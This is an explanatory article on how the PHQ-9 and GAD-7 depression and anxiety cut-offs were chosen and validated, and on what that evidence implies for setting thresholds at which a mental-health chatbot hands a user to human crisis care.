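# PHQ-9 and GAD-7 cut-offs as a model for when a mental-health chatbot should hand a user to human crisis care

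## What the questionnaires measure and what a chatbot has to decide

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) and the Generalised Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) are short questionnaires on which people report their own symptoms of depression and anxiety, respectively. Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams, Kurt Kroenke and colleagues developed both questionnaires, which are free to copy. Clinicians use the scores to track a patient's symptoms over time and to screen for disorders in people not yet identified as unwell. A person screens positive by scoring at or above a cut-off, usually 10 on either questionnaire.

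Chatbot developers face a similar decision. People talk to chatbots about low mood, panic and suicide, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users indicate a suicide plan or intent. Some of these conversations call for a human, and the developer needs a rule for when. One option is to use a severity predictor, a language model that estimates a symptom score or risk level from a conversation. The developer then sets an escalation threshold, the estimate at which the chatbot brings in human help. The questionnaires are an obvious place to look for this threshold, since researchers have compared their cut-offs with clinical interviews for 25 years.

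### The two questionnaires

The PHQ-9 grew out of PRIME-MD, a slower procedure that its developers built in the early 1990s. Patients filled in a one-page screener, and a clinician then questioned them about whatever they had ticked. According to *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, the Joint Commission's manual for the later questionnaires, this took 11 to 12 minutes of a clinician's time for a patient with a diagnosis and 5 to 6 for a patient without one, which was too long for a busy clinic. The developers therefore turned it into a form that patients complete alone, and the PHQ-9 is the depression part of that form.

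The PHQ-9's nine items match the nine criteria for major depression in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), the handbook of American psychiatry. Respondents mark how often each problem has bothered them over the last two weeks: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27.

| Item | Ruth's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
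| 1. Little interest or pleasure in doing things | More than half the days | 2 |
| 2. Feeling down, depressed or hopeless | More than half the days | 2 |
| 3. Sleeping badly or too much | Nearly every day | 3 |
| 4. Feeling tired | Nearly every day | 3 |
| 5. Poor appetite or overeating | Several days | 1 |
| 6. Feeling bad about yourself, or a failure | Several days | 1 |
| 7. Trouble concentrating | Several days | 1 |
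| 8. Moving or speaking slowly, or being restless | Not at all | 0 |
| 9. Thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting yourself | Several days | 1 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

Cut-offs at 5, 10, 15 and 20 divide the PHQ-9 total into levels of severity. Santa Clara County's *Patient Health Questionnaire 9 (PHQ 9)* (2024) pairs each level with an action that Kroenke and Spitzer proposed in 2002.

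| Score | Severity | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | None or minimal | None |
| 5–9 | Mild | Wait and watch; repeat the PHQ-9 at follow-up |
| 10–14 | Moderate | Treatment plan; consider counselling, follow-up or medication |
| 15–19 | Moderately severe | Active treatment with medication, psychotherapy or both |
| 20–27 | Severe | Start medication at once; speed up referral to a specialist if impairment is severe or treatment is not working |

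Ruth's 14 makes her depression moderate, and she screens positive at the cut-off of 10.

Clinicians can also read the same answers as a checklist. A person meets the pattern for major depression if they report five or more symptoms at least "more than half the days", including item 1 or item 2. Item 9 counts towards the five at any score above zero. Ruth meets the pattern with items 1 to 4 and item 9. If she had put her single point on item 8 instead of item 9, her total would still be 14, in the moderate band. But she would have only four qualifying symptoms, and none of her answers would prompt anyone to ask her about self-harm.

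The GAD-7 works the same way with seven items, and the total runs from 0 to 21. Concussions Ontario's *GAD-7* (2025) lists trouble relaxing, becoming easily annoyed, and "feeling afraid as if something awful might happen" among the items. The University of Washington's *GAD-7 Anxiety Severity* (2017) uses scores of 5, 10 and 15 to mark mild, moderate and severe anxiety, and recommends 10 as the cut-off "for further evaluation". The questionnaire is also moderately good at detecting panic disorder, social anxiety disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder, so a high score doesn't show which of these a person has. It has no question about self-harm, so even a score of 21 doesn't show whether someone is at risk of suicide.

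### Checking a score against an interview

Researchers test a cut-off by comparing its results with a more trustworthy assessment of the same people, called the reference standard. For depression, this is usually a diagnostic interview. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes semi-structured interviews, designed for trained clinicians who may probe and use their judgement, from fully structured ones, which a lay interviewer can run without clinical judgement.

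In the original validation study, *The PHQ-9* (2001), Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams had mental health professionals telephone 580 primary care patients within 48 hours after the patients filled in the form. The interviewers did not know the patients' scores. A cut-off of 10 divides the patients as follows.

| | Major depression at interview | No major depression at interview | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
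| PHQ-9 of 10 or more | 36 | 67 | 103 |
| PHQ-9 below 10 | 5 | 472 | 477 |
| **Total** | 41 | 539 | 580 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 36 of 41, or 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 472 of 539, also 88%. The base rate is the share of the whole group who have the condition, here 41 of 580, or 7%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 36 of 103, or 35%. It is much lower than sensitivity and specificity because people without major depression outnumber those with it thirteen to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces 67 false alarms, compared with 36 correctly flagged cases.

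What counts as a false alarm also depends on which condition the researchers were looking for. The cut-off wrongly flagged 67 patients as having major depression, but the interviewer diagnosed 34 of them with another depressive disorder.

### What a positive screen is for

A test that is wrong about two thirds of the people it flags would be a poor basis for treatment, and screening programmes do not use it as one. Negeri and colleagues define depression screening as a two-stage process. A questionnaire with a preset cut-off first sorts people who have not otherwise been identified as possibly depressed, and clinicians then assess those who screened positive to see whether they meet the criteria for major depression. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), likewise says every positive result should lead to further assessment to confirm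 the diagnosis, gauge severity and look for other psychological problems. A clinician has to rule out ordinary grief, a history of mania, and physical illness or drugs as the cause, and Ruth's form cannot rule out any of them.

A positive screen also doesn't lead directly to crisis care. The action table doesn't mention a crisis line or an ambulance, and even a score in the severe band leads to medication and a quicker referral. The second stage must also be available, and the USPSTF warns that inadequate support and follow-up after screening may cause harm. The American task force still recommends screening, but its Canadian and British counterparts do not.

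Another mismatch with chatbots is who the screening is meant for. The American recommendation covers adults with no recognised signs of depression. For everyone else, Mabry-Hernandez and Ching (2026), in *Screening for Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults*, advise connecting any person who voices concerns or reports symptoms to appropriate care. A user who has spent a week telling a chatbot about sleepless nights and hopelessness has already reported symptoms, and in a clinic would get a proper conversation without having to reach a cut-off score.

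### The ladder of escalation

In a clinic, a score that reaches the cut-off leads to one next step, an assessment by someone on site or at the next appointment. By default, a chatbot has no one to do that assessment, so its developer has to choose among actions that range from slight to drastic. Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental-health company Spring Health, note that no universal guidelines yet exist on what a chatbot must do when a user may be suicidal.

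The mildest action is to ask the user directly about safety or suicidal thoughts, so that the chatbot doesn't have to guess. This is not yet escalation, because no one else is brought in. In the scoring guide that Bentley and colleagues tested, a chatbot that fails to clarify possible risk gets the worst rating, "High Potential for Harm", while one that asks needless safety questions is only suboptimal.

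The next step is to show a crisis line, a confidential service where trained staff or volunteers talk to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT displays a small "Help is available" message when the company's systems detect possible distress. The user still has to make the call, and the crisis line's responders cannot see the chat. A chatbot may not need a cut-off score to decide when to show the number. Hospital staff using the screening tool in the US National Institute of Mental Health's *asQ Toolkit* (2025) give crisis-line details to all patients, whatever their answers.

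A live handover goes further, because a human joins while the user is still there. Crisis services and a University of Chicago report on the American 988 crisis line call this a "warm handoff" or "attended transfer". A live handover needs staff on duty. When OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it was still only exploring a network of licensed professionals whom users could reach through ChatGPT.

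The most serious step is for the company to alert somebody else, either a person the user has named or an emergency service. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version of the first option. An adult user nominates a friend or relative in advance, automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers look at the case before any message goes out. This process has the same two stages as screening, with a reviewer in place of the clinician. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

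Each step of escalation gives the user less control. Mistakenly alerting a relative reveals something the user may have wanted to keep private, which is worse than the brief irritation of an unnecessary question. A developer therefore probably needs several escalation thresholds rather than one.

### Severity, disorder and danger

Before picking a threshold, the developer has to decide whether it should track symptom severity, the presence of a disorder, or present danger of suicide. Symptom severity is a matter of degree and describes how much a person has suffered over the last two weeks. Whether a disorder is present is a yes-or-no judgement that also depends on the person's history and on what else could explain the symptoms. Present danger of suicide concerns the next hours or days.

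A case in the Joint Commission manual shows how symptom severity, diagnosis and suicide risk are assessed separately. A 43-year-old woman who looks sad and complains of fatigue scores 16 on the PHQ-9, which makes her symptoms moderately severe. Her answers fit the pattern for major depression, but the physician diagnoses it only after asking about mania, physical causes and bereavement. She has also marked item 9, and the physician asks about that separately and finds no significant suicidal potential. The physician takes only the severity directly from the form, and the manual requires a clinical interview for any final decision about the risk of self-harm.

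Medical bodies also use separate procedures for depression and suicide risk. The USPSTF recommends screening for depression but judges the evidence insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of screening for suicide risk. Where clinics do screen for suicide risk, a trained clinician follows up a positive result with a conversation, for which NIMH's *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment* is a guide. Its emergency-department version includes a question about thoughts of killing yourself "right now", and a patient who answers yes needs an urgent evaluation and must not be left alone. Neither the PHQ-9 nor the GAD-7 has such a question. Item 9 of the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks and combines a passing wish to be dead with thoughts of self-injury.

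The upper steps of the ladder are responses to danger, whereas severity is a better guide to whether someone should see a doctor or therapist in the coming weeks. At present, ChatGPT does not seem to track even severity closely. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) matched the chats of 766 people with their scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without item 9. In health-related conversations, ChatGPT pointed people who scored 10 or higher towards professional help 16.9% of the time, compared with 16.0% for people who scored lower.

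### From answers to inference

A chatbot can administer the questionnaire directly. The chatbot in *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) chats for up to 20 turns, then asks the nine PHQ-9 questions in order, repeats a question when the answer is ambiguous, and adds up the points. Since the user has still answered the nine questions, it is reasonable to apply the established cut-offs.

In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate PHQ-9 totals from users' first week of conversation with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, without asking the questionnaire's questions. They suggest that such a model could trigger escalation when a user moves from one severity band into the next, although they add that alerts about worsening symptoms need further validation first. This would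 turn bands that clinicians use to plan treatment into a signal for bringing in a human. The researchers all work for Ash's developer, Slingshot AI, and hold equity in it.

In PRIME-MD, a clinician questioned the patient. With the PHQ-9, patients answer nine fixed questions on their own, and the severity predictor from Tieleman and colleagues uses no questions. Its score still runs from 0 to 27, so it is easy to overlook how much else has changed. With a questionnaire, everyone answers the same items about the same two weeks, researchers choose a cut-off by comparing the totals with interviews, and a clinician who can overrule the score sees each person who screens positive. Tieleman and colleagues checked their model against questionnaire scores, not interviews, and whether anyone reviews a flagged user depends on the product. Before using a predictor to decide when a user needs a human,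 a chatbot's designers need to know which parts of the questionnaire method still apply and whether they are enough.

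## How the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 was chosen and checked

Once researchers have questionnaire scores and interview diagnoses for the same people, they calculate sensitivity and specificity at each possible cut-off, plot the results as a curve and pick a point on it. The GAD-7's developers did the same. Picking the point takes judgment, and the PHQ-9 measurements leave a fair amount of room for it.

### The first 580 interviews

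Kroenke and colleagues collected questionnaires from 6,000 patients between 1997 and 1999, half of them in primary care clinics and half in obstetrics and gynaecology clinics. Midway through recruitment, a clinical psychologist and three psychiatric social workers began telephoning every new primary care participant who had a phone and agreed to talk, and they interviewed 580. These patients resembled the others at their clinics in demographics, everyday functioning and rates of psychiatric diagnosis, so the sample was not obviously unrepresentative.

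Hiding the scores from the interviewers matters because an interviewer who knew that a patient had scored 18 might press harder on low mood, and the score would then influence the diagnosis. The 48-hour limit also matters because the questionnaire and the diagnosis both concern the previous two weeks, and after a long gap they would cover different periods.

The interviewers took their diagnostic questions from PRIME-MD, the PHQ-9's predecessor, so patients answered similar questions twice. This probably made it easier for the interview and the PHQ-9 to agree.

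The interviewers found major depression in 41 patients (average PHQ-9 score 17.1), another depressive disorder in 65 (average 10.4) and no depressive disorder in 474 (average 3.3). But the groups' scores overlapped. Five patients with major depression scored below 10, and two with no depressive disorder scored 20 or more. No cut-off can sort everyone correctly, so choosing one means trading missed cases against false alarms. In the table below, the rows for 5 and 20 were calculated from the number of patients in each severity band, and the other rows are the figures Kroenke and colleagues published.

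| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98% | 66% | 34% |
| 9 | 95% | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| 12 | 83% | 92% | 8% |
| 15 | 68% | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 34% | 99% | 1% |

### From a table to a curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this table. Each cut-off is a dot, with its false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and its sensitivity on the vertical axis. A cut-off of 20 sits near the bottom left, with few false alarms and few cases found. Lowering the cut-off moves the dot up and to the right, steeply at first and then almost horizontally. Lowering it from 10 to 5 identifies four more of the 41 patients with major depression and adds 116 false alarms. A questionnaire no better than chance would produce a diagonal line from the bottom left corner to the top right.

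The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. The AUC in the 2001 study was 0.95. The AUC doesn't show which cut-off to use, so a developer who knows only the AUC of a severity predictor knows how well it ranks users but not where to set the escalation threshold.

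The usual way to choose a cut-off is to maximise Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. On the ROC plot, J is a cut-off's height above the chance diagonal. J is 0 for a test that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect test. The formula gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, however serious a missed case or a false alarm is in practice.

On the 2001 figures, Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.79 at a cut-off of 9, 0.76 at 10, 0.72 at 11 and 0.75 at 12. The best cut-off by this measure was 9, so the original table does not support the statement in *The Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) Algorithm* (He, Levis and colleagues, 2020) that the standard cut-off of 10 "was set to maximize combined sensitivity and specificity".

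### Why multiples of five

In 2001, Kroenke and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing severity bands that start at 5, 10, 15 and 20. The first was that these numbers are "simple for clinicians to remember and apply". The second was that different boundaries made no noticeable difference to how well the bands tracked patients' health and functioning.

Primary care patients in higher PHQ-9 bands reported more days in the past three months when their symptoms had interfered with their usual activities. From the lowest band to the highest, the averages were 2.4, 6.7, 11.4, 16.6 and 28.1 days. The increase is steady up to the severe band, with no unusual jump at 10, so the data show no natural break between people who are ill and people who are not.

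Tieleman and colleagues suggest that a chatbot might escalate when a user's estimated score moves into the next band. A rise from 14 to 15 would then trigger an alert, while a rise from 11 to 14 would not, because of boundaries that the PHQ-9's developers chose partly for convenience.

In their 2002 article, Kroenke and Spitzer recommended a cut-off of 10 "if a single screening cutpoint were to be chosen", but they called scores from 10 to 14 a grey zone. Of the 48 interviewed patients in that zone, 8 had major depression, 17 had another depressive disorder and 23 had no depressive disorder.

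### How much could be luck

The standard cut-off comes from this one study, as Levis, Benedetti and Thombs (2019) point out in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression*. The study had 41 cases, so each one changes the sensitivity by more than two percentage points. Sensitivity drops from 95% at a cut-off of 9 to 88% at 10, a difference of three patients. The 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure is about 74% to 95%.

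Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured how far chance can move the "best" cut-off in studies of this kind. They treated the records of 44,503 people from 100 PHQ-9 studies as a complete population, in which J was highest at a cut-off of 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes (100, 200, 500 and 1,000 people) and found the cut-off with the highest J in each sample.

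Every sample came from the same population, so any difference between their best cut-offs was due to chance. In samples of 100 people, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 and matched the correct value of 8 in only 17% of samples. In samples of 1,000, it still ranged from 5 to 11 and was correct in a third of samples.

The procedure also overstated the questionnaire's accuracy. The cut-off that performs best in a small sample usually does so partly by chance, so measuring its accuracy in the same sample gives too high an estimate. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. When the researchers fixed the cut-off at 8 before drawing the samples, the average bias nearly disappeared at every sample size.

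Most real studies are small enough for this to matter. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 accuracy studies of depression questionnaires, in which the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Three quarters of the studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of those the researchers recommended the cut-off they had found.

*Utility of the PHQ-9 to identify major depressive disorder*, a Spanish study of 178 primary care patients, concluded that a cut-off of 12 worked better than 10. Sensitivity was 0.84 and specificity 0.78 at 12, compared with 0.95 and 0.67 at 10. Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.62 at both cut-offs, so choosing 12 means accepting more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms.

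A chatbot developer who tunes an escalation threshold on a few hundred conversations can expect the same two problems. The threshold may be too high or too low, and the developer will overestimate its accuracy unless they measure it on new conversations.

### The check against 100 studies

The best evidence on the cut-off is the 2021 meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues, which supplied the records for that resampling experiment. They searched for studies up to May 2018 in which adults completed the PHQ-9 and a validated diagnostic interview within two weeks of each other. They excluded people recruited from psychiatric services or because of known symptoms. Of 127 eligible studies, 100 provided data, covering 44,503 participants, including 4,541 with major depression.

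Negeri and colleagues asked for each participant's data instead of relying on published results, because researchers often publish only the cut-offs that did well in their sample. Levis and colleagues describe a 2015 meta-analysis of published figures in which this selective reporting made sensitivity seem to rise with the cut-off over part of the range. That can't happen within one group of people, because raising the cut-off never flags more of them. With the raw scores, Negeri and colleagues could calculate accuracy at every cut-off from 5 to 15 in every study.

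They analysed the studies separately by type of interview and gave priority to the 47 that used semi-structured interviews. These studies included 11,234 people, of whom 1,528 had major depression. The table gives some of the pooled results and the J values calculated from them.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
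| 9 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| **10** | **0.85** | **0.85** | **0.70** |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

The cut-off of 10 performs best, so the choice based on 41 cases also holds in data with 1,528 cases. The PHQ-9's accuracy is a little lower than in the original study, with an AUC of 0.90 instead of 0.95. When Negeri and colleagues included only people who were not already diagnosed or in treatment, specificity at 10 rose to 0.89 and sensitivity stayed the same.

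Youden's J is 0.70 at a cut-off of 10 and 0.69 at both 9 and 11. That difference is too small to favour 10, given that the confidence interval for sensitivity at 10 runs from 0.79 to 0.89. The evidence supports a cut-off somewhere around 9 to 11.

The three cut-offs have nearly equal J values, but they would have different effects in a clinic. Raising the cut-off from 9 to 11 reduces the number of cases found from 89 to 81 per 100 people with major depression, and the number of false alarms from 20 to 12 per 100 people without it. J weights these two changes equally, so it can't show which cut-off is better.

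The pooled figures are also averages over studies that differed a good deal, so results may well differ in a new group of patients. The 27 missing studies are less of a worry, since adding the published results of 11 of them did not change the pooled figures.

### The interview changes the answer

The PHQ-9 looks noticeably worse at finding depression in the other 53 studies, which used scripted interviews. Negeri and colleagues separately analysed the studies that used the MINI (Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview), a particularly short scripted interview.

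| | Semi-structured | Fully structured | MINI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 47 | 20 | 33 |
| Participants | 11,234 | 17,167 | 16,102 |
| Sensitivity at 10 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Specificity at 10 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Cut-off with the highest J | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The questionnaire and its scoring were the same throughout, so the gap seems to arise mainly because the interviews do not all classify the same people as depressed.

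If a patient in a semi-structured interview reports sleeping badly, the clinician can ask why, and may decide that a newborn baby explains it better than depression does. A lay interviewer reading out a fully structured script can't make that judgement, although the script makes interviews more uniform and cheaper. The MINI's developers made it very quick and accepted that it would diagnose too many people as a result.

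Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Probability of major depression diagnostic classification*, found five earlier studies in which the same people had completed both a semi-structured and a fully structured interview. In the three with at least 100 participants, the fully structured interview produced more than twice as many diagnoses of major depression as the semi-structured one.

Levis and colleagues then compared interview types across 17,158 people from 57 studies, adjusting for PHQ-9 score, age, sex, country and clinical setting. Among people who scored 6 or less, the odds of a diagnosis were about three times as high with a fully structured interview as with a semi-structured one, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Among people who scored 16 or more, the odds were half as high with a fully structured interview. The odds of a diagnosis were about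 twice as high with the MINI as with the most common fully structured interview, the CIDI (Composite International Diagnostic Interview).

Extra diagnoses among low scorers greatly lower measured sensitivity, because there are so many low scorers. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have major depression, and that the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85%. It flags 85 of the 100 people with depression and leaves 765 of the other 900 unflagged. If a scripted interview wrongly diagnoses depression in 30 of those 765, the study counts 130 cases. The PHQ-9 flagged only 85 of them, so its measured sensitivity falls to 65%. Its measured specificity barely changes, from 85% to 84% (735 of 870).

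This is close to the pattern in the table. It also explains why the best cut-off falls to 8, since the additional cases have low scores and a lower cut-off picks up some of them.

The semi-structured results are probably more trustworthy, because these interviews come closest to how a clinician makes a diagnosis and seem to be more repeatable. Levis and colleagues cite small studies in which researchers interviewed the same people twice, days apart. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement on current major depression was 0.74 for the most common semi-structured interview and 0.52 for the CIDI. Since even 0.74 is well short of perfect, some of the PHQ-9's apparent mistakes must be mistakes in the interview.

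A chatbot developer therefore needs to choose a reference standard before choosing a threshold. Two teams could test the same severity predictor on similar users, one against clinicians' judgments and the other against a scripted interview, and arrive at thresholds two points apart.

### The checklist that lost to the total

The PHQ-9's checklist rule for detecting major depression copies the diagnostic criteria by looking for five qualifying symptoms. He et al. compared this rule with the total score in 54 studies with 16,688 participants. Measured against semi-structured interviews, the results were:

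| Scoring rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist, all nine items need at least 2 points to count | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Checklist, item 9 counts from 1 point | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Total of 10 or more | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The checklist misses around 40% of people with major depression. This is partly arithmetic. Five symptoms at 2 points each add up to 10, so the strict version can only flag people who would screen positive on the total anyway. It also doesn't count many milder symptoms. Someone who has four symptoms nearly every day, another four on several days and no thoughts of death scores 16, but neither version flags them.

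The checklist is much stricter than a cut-off of 10, but not a much worse test. In the original 2001 sample, it had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 94%, the same as a cut-off of 14. A clinic that wants to miss fewer people can lower a cut-off from 14 to 10, but it can't loosen the checklist without rewriting it. He et al. recommend the total score partly for this reason.

### What the best cut-off is best for

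Negeri and colleagues reported the cut-off with the highest combined accuracy as a reference point, but wrote that there is "no clinical reason" to use it in practice on that basis. They advise clinicians to choose a cut-off based on what happens after correct and incorrect results, and how many follow-up assessments the clinic can manage. To help with this choice, they built an online calculator that estimates the number of true and false positives at each cut-off.

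The direct way to compare cut-offs would be to test in trials which one leaves patients better off. Negeri and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial that compared screening with no screening and used the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8. It applied a cut-off of 10 to people who had survived a heart attack or a similar emergency within the past year. Only 7% screened positive, which left fewer than 40 such patients in each intervention group. The trial found no benefit from screening, but with so few patients it could not show whether 10 was a good cut-off.

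Any single cut-off also discards information. Someone who scores 10 and someone who scores 27 both screen positive, although the second is far more likely to have major depression. He et al. suggest replacing the yes-or-no result with a statistical model that estimates each patient's probability of major depression from their exact score and characteristics. The model could also give some questions more weight than others. A severity predictor is meant to do something similar with a conversation. He et al. thought that even their 16,688 participants, all assessed by diagnostic interview, were too few to build such a model with acceptable precision.

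## Why a cut-off performs differently in a new population

The GAD-7's cut-off of 10 comes from a larger study than the PHQ-9's, but its performance has held up less well in later studies. In the original study, 89% of people with generalised anxiety disorder scored 10 or more, but the average across 35 studies in the latest large review was 64%. A developer who uses an existing cut-off in a chatbot risks a similar drop, because the chatbot's users are another new population.

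### The original study and the later ones

Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006), in *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, recruited 2,740 patients at 15 American primary care clinics and interviewed a random 965 of those who agreed to a telephone call. A psychologist or psychiatric social worker who didn't know the patient's GAD-7 score conducted each interview within a week. The interviewers used the generalised anxiety questions from the semi-structured SCID (Structured Clinical Interview for DSM) and diagnosed the disorder in 73 patients. Those patients had an average GAD-7 score of 14.4, compared with 4.9 for the rest. The J values in the table are calculated from the published figures.

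| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| **10** | **0.89** | **0.82** | **0.71** |
| 11 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 13 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

Spitzer and colleagues settled on 10 because both figures were above 80% there and sensitivity was still close to its highest.

The Cochrane systematic review *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales* (Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2025) covered 48 studies of the GAD-7 or its two-question short form, with 19,228 participants in 27 countries. For each study, it used the accuracy at a cut-off of 10, or at 8 or 9 if the researchers had not supplied a figure for 10.

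| | Original 965 patients | Average in the 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised anxiety disorder: sensitivity | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder: specificity | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Any anxiety disorder: sensitivity | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Any anxiety disorder: specificity | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The averages include the original 965 patients, who also appear in a second paper, *Anxiety disorders in primary care* (2007). Without them, the average sensitivity would be slightly lower still.

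Sensitivity fell and specificity rose, as they do when a clinic raises its cut-off. In the average later study, a cut-off of 10 performed almost exactly like a cut-off of 13 in the original one. Much of the change therefore seems to have occurred because people in the later studies tended to score lower, whether or not they had the disorder. The questionnaire's ability to rank people fell by less, from an AUC of 0.91 to 0.86. The cut-off with the highest J in the review was 7, again three points lower than in the original study.

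An earlier meta-analysis by Plummer and colleagues (2016), *Screening for anxiety disorders with the GAD-7 and GAD-2*, pooled 12 samples with 5,223 people. It favoured a GAD-7 cut-off of 8, with a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.84, although cut-offs from 7 to 10 gave similar results. Aktürk and colleagues calculate that in a group of 1,000 people, 120 of whom have generalised anxiety disorder, lowering the cut-off from 10 to 7 would identify 19 more people with the disorder but add 115 false alarms.

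The GAD-7 performs worse at detecting anxiety disorders in general than at detecting generalised anxiety disorder. At a cut-off of 10, it misses about half of people with any anxiety disorder. This is because its developers drew most of their trial questions from the criteria for generalised anxiety disorder, while the broader category includes panic disorder and phobias. Someone who panics in crowds but is otherwise calm may have little to report when asked about constant worry.

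### Choosing a cut-off and testing it on the same people

Part of the GAD-7's original 89% sensitivity at a cut-off of 10 was probably luck, because researchers chose the cut-off and tested it on the same sample. A cut-off of 11 would have missed only five more patients in that sample.

Spitzer and colleagues guarded against this when they chose the GAD-7's seven questions. They used the answers of 1,184 patients who had not been interviewed, then checked the choice in two other groups. But they chose and tested the cut-off on the same 965 people.

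Later researchers have mostly chosen cut-offs the same way, with far less data. In 37 of the 48 studies in the Cochrane review, they chose a cut-off after seeing the results, and in 16 of those they did not clearly say how. The median study had 217 participants. In the PHQ-9 resampling experiment by Levis and colleagues, samples of 200 people overstated sensitivity by 4.9 percentage points on average. The best cut-off in those samples ranged from 3 to 14 and was correct 22% of the time, according to the study's accepted manuscript, *Variability and bias in optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates*.

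Specificity stayed within one percentage point of the true value at every sample size. People without depression are numerous and mostly have very low scores, so moving the cut-off by a point or two reclassifies few of them. There are fewer people with depression, and their scores are spread widely around 13, so the same change can add or lose a sizeable share of cases.

This optimism is too small to explain the GAD-7's decline. In the experiment, samples of 500 and 1,000 had about 50 and 100 cases of depression and overstated sensitivity by 2.2 and 1.8 points. The original GAD-7 study had 73 cases, so if the two questionnaires behave alike, optimism accounts for about 2 of the 25 points. Ordinary sampling error doesn't explain the rest, because the 95% confidence interval for the original sensitivity is 80% to 95%.

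Researchers who find an unusual best cut-off often say that their patients need a different one, but the experiment by Levis and colleagues found the same scatter in best cut-offs among samples from a single population. For the PHQ-9, large analyses of individual patients' data have found no substantive differences in accuracy between groups of participants. A claim that some group needs its own cut-off therefore deserves suspicion if it rests on one small study.

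For the GAD-7, though, some of the differences are too large to be chance. Four studies in the Cochrane review tested a cut-off of 10 on general primary care patients. Among people with generalised anxiety disorder, 6 of 67 screened positive in one study, 34 of 89 in another, 65 of 73 in the original sample and 94 of 106 at a clinic in Zimbabwe. All four studies used the same cut-off, so the choice of cut-off can't explain these differences either.

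Aktürk and colleagues could not explain most of this variation. They list translation, culture, national diagnostic habits and recruitment methods as plausible causes. Three quarters of the 48 studies used a language other than English, and a phrase such as "several days" may not mean quite the same thing in each language. The GAD-7's accuracy for generalised anxiety disorder did not clearly differ with study quality or the choice of interview, although the choice of interview matters a great deal for the PHQ-9.

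### Who is in the group

Sensitivity and specificity are averages over the people tested, not fixed properties of the questionnaire. They change when the mix of people changes, which researchers call a spectrum effect. Sensitivity depends on how ill the people with the condition are, since severe cases are easier to detect than borderline ones. Specificity depends on what other health problems the people without the condition have.

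In the original PHQ-9 study, 33 of the 474 patients with no depressive disorder scored 10 or more, a specificity of 93%. Of the 65 patients who had a depressive disorder other than major depression, 34 scored 10 or more, a specificity of 48%. The published specificity of 88% combines both groups, and it is high because patients with no depressive disorder greatly outnumbered the others. In a clinic where half of the people without major depression had another depressive disorder, the same cut-off would have a specificity of about 70%.

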